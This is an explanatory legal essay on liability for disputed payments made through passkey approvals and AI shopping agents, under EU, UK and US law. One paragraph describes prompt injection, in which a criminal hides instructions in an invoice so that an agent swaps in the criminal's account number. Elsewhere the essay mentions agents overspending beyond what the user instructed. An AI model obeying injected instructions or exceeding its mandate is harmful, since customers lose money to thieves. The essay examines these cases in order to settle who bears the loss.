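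The customer who ordered leaflets could have two disputes. One is with the bank, over whether it has to refund the 4,800 euros. The other is with the printing firm, over whether they had a contract and at what price. Different laws apply, so the customer could get a refund from the bank and still owe the firm 480 euros.

### Consent and proof under current EU law

The rules now in force come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), or PSD2. Under Article 64, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form that the payer and the bank agreed. The British counterpart, in *Rights and Obligations in Relation to the Provision of Payment Services*, also lets a payer consent to a series of payments, so a mandate can count as consent. If the bank's contract defines consent as passing a passkey check on the bank's prompt, a customer who passed the check will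 struggle to argue that they never consented.

If a customer denies a payment, Article 72 requires the bank to prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault, according to Better Regulation's *Article 72 Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions*. Under the second paragraph of the European Union's text, the recorded use of a payment instrument is "not necessarily" sufficient to prove that the payer authorised the payment, acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent. A bank that alleges fraud or gross negligence needs supporting evidence.

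A court may well find the record convincing if the phone was at the customer's home, the signature covered the exact account number, and nobody reported a theft. But the bank can't win just by showing that the signature verifies.

If the payment was unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to cover up to 50 euros after a loss or theft, or the whole amount if they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. Businesses have less protection because PSD2 lets them agree with their bank that Article 72 won't apply. If the leaflets were for a company, its contract with the bank could make the approval record much stronger evidence.

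### What the new Payment Services Regulation changes

The replacement isn't law yet. Parliament still had to vote on the Council's version when Berryman wrote about it in early November 2026. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR Final Compromise Texts Published* describes a 21-month period between entry into force and application, so the new rules are unlikely to apply before late 2028.

The April compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) would require the bank, under Article 55, to prove that a disputed payment was authorised, whereas PSD2 requires proof that it was authenticated. Under the same article, even strong customer authentication, the EU's term for a check with two independent factors (such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint), would not necessarily be sufficient proof of authorisation.

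Before deciding against the customer, the bank would have to ask what happened and consider the answer. It couldn't treat silence alone as proof of consent. Customers would have 18 months to report a payment, up from 13.

Article 49 adds that a payment is not authorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the customer's consent. This fits prompt injection quite well, because a criminal who hides instructions in an invoice and gets the agent to change the account number has arguably modified the payment. The rule is a poor fit for the agent's own mistakes, such as misreading 480 as 4,800, because the agent isn't obviously a third party and the article doesn't mention software acting for the customer.

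Lawmakers also disagreed about how much a customer has to know to authorise a payment. Parliament's earlier position required the payer to intend the payment with full knowledge of facts including the amount, the recipient and the purpose. *PSR* (2024), a response from the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, objected to such a subjective test. A bank can record what it displayed but not what the customer knew. Article 49 in the April text requires consent but doesn't add the full-knowledge test. This is easier for banks to apply, but it gives a customer who approved a clear prompt by mistake less room to dispute the payment.

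Another article would sometimes make the approval record irrelevant. According to *The monitoring you have to prove* (Berryman, 2026), the bank would have to refund a payment if it couldn't give the customer evidence that both the payer's and the payee's providers had monitored it for fraud. It could then refuse only if the customer had committed fraud. A bank with a valid signature approving a payment of 4,800 euros could therefore still owe a refund because it kept no evidence of monitoring. Berryman points out that the text doesn't specify how one bank would prove what the other did.

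The regulation would also limit ways to avoid asking the customer. Payments that a merchant initiates, such as subscriptions, can go ahead without a new authentication each time. Berryman argues in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (2026) that an agent's purchase doesn't qualify if the customer asked for it, because the payer triggered the payment. The customer could give a standing mandate to the printing firm itself, but a mandate to the agent wouldn't be enough. If a bank relied on some other exemption and the payment turned out to be unauthorised, the customer would bear no loss under the April text unless they had acted fraudulently.

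A different refund right might help customers who sign broad mandates. It covers authorised payments made by or through the payee, as in many card purchases, if the authorisation didn't fix the exact amount and the payee charged more than the customer could reasonably have expected. The customer has eight weeks to claim and may have to prove both conditions. Someone who signed a mandate with a limit of 5,000 euros would struggle to prove that a bill for 4,800 was more than they could reasonably have expected.

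### What a qualified electronic signature adds

Under Article 25 of eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification, a court can't reject an electronic signature as evidence solely because it is electronic or doesn't meet the highest standard, called "qualified". A qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. It requires a certificate from a supervised provider that has checked the signer's identity, and it must be created with a certified device or service.

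An ordinary passkey signature isn't a qualified electronic signature, because no qualified certificate links the key to a named person. The bank can still use the signature as evidence, but it has to use its own records to show whose key it was.

National law can go further. Germany's code of civil procedure treats a document with a valid qualified signature as apparently genuine unless facts raise serious doubt that the signer made the statement. That would help the printing firm enforce a contract the customer denies signing, because the customer would have to present those facts. In a refund dispute with the bank, Article 72 would presumably still apply.

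People can still dispute an electronic approval that has the same legal status as a handwritten signature. They can argue that someone deceived them about a document they signed by hand, and they can make the same argument if a screen showed them the wrong payee.

### Contracts made by software in the United States

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Under section 9, an electronic signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. This can be proved "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure worked. The printing firm could rely on a passkey record, attestation and the bank's enrolment checks. Section 9 creates no presumption that the key's owner signed, so the customer can respond with evidence that someone else had the phone.

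Section 14 lets software form a contract even if no individual was aware of what it did or reviewed the terms, so the firm might not need an approval record. If the customer sent an agent to buy leaflets and it agreed to pay 480 euros, the customer probably has a contract. The drafters' official comments discuss the possibility of programs that learn and act autonomously, and leave it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

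The federal E-SIGN Act similarly stops courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because software helped to form it, provided the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Neither law settles when a language model's mistake is attributable to its user. A court would have to look at what the customer asked for, what the firm knew, and perhaps who designed the agent.

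A confirmation prompt can also remove a defence. Section 10 of UETA lets individuals avoid the effects of some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's automated system, but only if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. A shop gives them that chance by showing the full order and asking for approval.

### "Unauthorized transfer" under Regulation E

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from US consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The law behind the regulation puts the burden on the bank to prove that a transfer was authorized.

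One exception matters for agents. If the consumer gave a person a card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this to a relative or co-worker who spends more than the consumer allowed.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. It concludes that once a consumer has given an agent credentials to make payments, the law presumes the agent's transfers are authorized, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. It describes the question as largely settled for disputes between customers and banks.

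Goodwin's reading may be too confident. The Consumer Bankers Association says it's uncertain how existing consumer protection rules apply to agents' payments, even though its members would benefit from Goodwin's reading. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, notes that the regulation doesn't say whether an agent counts as a person with authority to transfer funds. But a customer who argues that software isn't a person could still lose, because the court could decide that the agent was the customer's tool and so the customer initiated the transfer.

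The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that Regulation E as written would leave consumers without their usual dispute rights when an agent orders the wrong item or quantity. The think tank wants the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the regulation, to update it.

Banks also have to correct "errors", which Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) explains include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorized ones. A record of the exact order helps establish whether a transfer was incorrect. If the bank sent 4,800 for a 480 invoice, the bank made the error if the agent ordered 480, but it would be hard to call the transfer incorrect if the agent ordered 4,800.

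Requiring a separate approval for each payment could help the customer too. If the bank agreed to require approval for payments above 500 euros and has no record of it for a disputed payment above that limit, the missing record suggests that the agent had no authority to make the payment. A customer who handed over a password with no such limit has no comparable evidence.

### Rules for payments that agents start

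The law on payments made by AI agents is unsettled in both the US and Europe. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. The Ninth Circuit's decision on Perplexity's shopping agent concerned access to Amazon's servers, so it doesn't settle who pays for a mistaken purchase.

In Britain, HM Treasury opened a consultation in July, *Modernising Payment Services Regulation* (2026), which describes payments by agents as an opportunity the rules should support. The government plans to revoke the detailed regulations on strong customer authentication so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can write more flexible ones. It is also asking whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026). In October the FCA said it would develop a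 framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, as reported in PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). None of these changes is in force yet, so a customer with a dispute today has to rely on existing law.

Card disputes often end without going to court. The customer complains to the bank that issued the card, which can reverse the payment under the card network's rules (a chargeback). The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence. Online shops usually bear the loss from fraudulent purchases. If the buyer passed a check under 3-D Secure, the card industry's system for authenticating online purchases, the issuing bank generally bears it instead. A record of approval can therefore affect which company pays without proving anything against the customer.

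Those rules work best when the companies can see what the customer allowed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Berryman notes that one 3-D Secure field can hold a code for an agent's purchase, but the field only records how the requesting company labels the payment. Even if mandates fill that gap, the card networks will have to decide how much weight to give a valid mandate in a chargeback.

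### Four disputes over the same signature

In each of these disputes, the bank has a valid passkey signature for 4,800 euros, with the verification flag set, from a phone enrolled to the customer.

| The customer's account | Link in doubt | What the bank has to prove to avoid a refund in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| "A thief had my phone" | It was the account holder | The customer approved after all, or was fraudulent or grossly negligent |
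| "My brother used my phone" | It was the account holder | The customer consented to the brother's payment, or was fraudulent or grossly negligent |
| "The screen named a different payee" | The person saw the action | The customer consented to paying this account, and no fault in the bank's service affected the payment |
| "I tapped without reading" | The person understood the action and wanted it | The customer gave consent in the agreed form |

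The law handles **the stolen phone** best. A thief who watched the customer enter the PIN can pass the phone's check. An EU customer would lose at most 50 euros, and nothing on payments made after reporting the theft, unless the bank could prove fraud or gross negligence. Keeping a written PIN with the phone might qualify as gross negligence, which could leave the customer liable for the whole loss. In the US, a customer who reports the loss within two business days of discovering it normally owes no more than 50 dollars. Waiting longer can raise that to 500 dollars, and ignoring a bank statement for more than 60 days can raise it further. The commentary to Regulation E forbids banks to increase these amounts because the customer was careless with a PIN, so a US customer who kept the same written note could owe nothing extra.

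The case of **the relative** is harder, because the phone never left the house and the brother's fingerprint may be enrolled on it. In the EU, the payment is unauthorized if the customer didn't consent to it, but the bank could argue that enrolling the brother's fingerprint was grossly negligent. A court might reasonably distinguish letting a brother unlock the phone to play music from giving him access to a bank account. In the US, the outcome depends on whether the customer furnished the brother with access. If the customer lent him the phone to pay a $20 bill and he sent $4,800, the customer would probably bear the loss. If he took the phone while the customer slept, the transfer was unauthorized.

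**A wrong payee** dispute is about what the screen showed, and the bank may be the only party with good evidence of that. Suppose the page named the printing firm but the signed order contained a thief's account number. If an attacker altered the order, the April text would make the payment unauthorised. If the bank's page was faulty, the bank would fail to prove that its service worked correctly. The bank should keep the displayed text, the software version and any reports of similar faults. A customer's screenshot would also help, but few people take one before paying.

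The bank could answer that it paid the account number in the order. The April text treats a payment to the specified account number as correctly executed with regard to the payee, which protects banks when a customer supplies the wrong number. But correct execution doesn't establish that the customer consented to pay the thief. The regulation would also require banks to check the payee's name against the account number, and to refund a payment that went wrong because they didn't. This check could also catch a forged invoice if the customer heeds the warning.

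In the US, the customer's position is weaker if they pressed the button themselves, because an unauthorized transfer is one that someone else initiated. The customer would have to argue that the attacker initiated it, or that the bank made an error.

The bank's case is strongest after a **careless tap**, when the right person saw a screen with the right amount and completed the agreed procedure. In the EU, consent in the agreed form will probably be enough to authorize the payment, and in the US the consumer initiated the transfer. The bank may still have to refund the payment for another reason, such as missing evidence of monitoring. The April text would also require refunds for many consumers whom a criminal tricked into paying by impersonating their bank, if they report the fraud to the bank and the police. That rule doesn't cover a customer whose agent got the amount wrong.

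A careless customer may still get the money back. If 4,800 euros went to the honest printing firm for a 480-euro invoice, the customer can normally demand the extra 4,320 back as a mistaken payment, because the approval record doesn't change the price of the leaflets. If the money went to a thief, this claim is worth very little.

### Where doubtful losses should fall

Consumers have good reason to worry that banks will treat a signature as conclusive. A customer can't inspect the bank's display software or easily prove that they misread a prompt. People also approve requests they should refuse, often enough that a valid signature can be weak evidence of what they wanted. And companies don't always investigate properly when a customer denies approving a transaction. Rust's *Statement for the Record* (2026), written for the Consumer Federation of America, notes that in January 2025 the CFPB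 ordered Block, the company behind Cash App, to pay $175 million over failures that included inadequate investigation of unauthorized transactions.

US law on business payments can make a business bear the loss from a payment order that nobody authorised. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank can treat the order as the business's own if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The business can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order came neither through its own staff nor from someone who had gained access to its systems. That would be hard for a company whose compromised agent ran on its own computer. If the same rule applied to consumers, better approval technology could leave them worse off.

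A customer who received 5,000 leaflets can falsely deny ordering them, and if the bank believes the denial, the printing firm loses the goods and the money. Refunding every careless approval would also give customers less reason to read the next one. According to Ashfords, users won't trust agents if they bear the risk of every technically permitted payment, but providers may find agents uneconomic if they have to pay for every unexpected result.

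The EU's approach seems better than either extreme. The signature counts as evidence, so an honest shop or bank can use it against a false denial, but the bank has to do more when the customer gives a credible account of theft or a false screen. This is also fairer because the bank chooses the prompt, the device requirements and the records it keeps, so it could reduce much of the doubt before a dispute starts, which the customer often can't do. The rule protects customers less if they ignored a clear prompt, which is probably right unless the bank sent so many prompts that they couldn't realistically read them carefully.

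If the agent misread the invoice, perhaps neither the customer nor the bank should pay. Goodwin considers disputes between users and the platforms that start payments for them the greater risk. To make a claim against the platform, the customer would need the original invoice, the instruction to the agent and a log of how 480 became 4,800. Ashfords recommends that providers keep such records, including any warning signs and why the agent did or didn't ask for confirmation. It also warns that each company in the chain may have a contract that makes someone else responsible. The customer could then have good evidence of whose software made the mistake, even though no company has agreed to pay for it.
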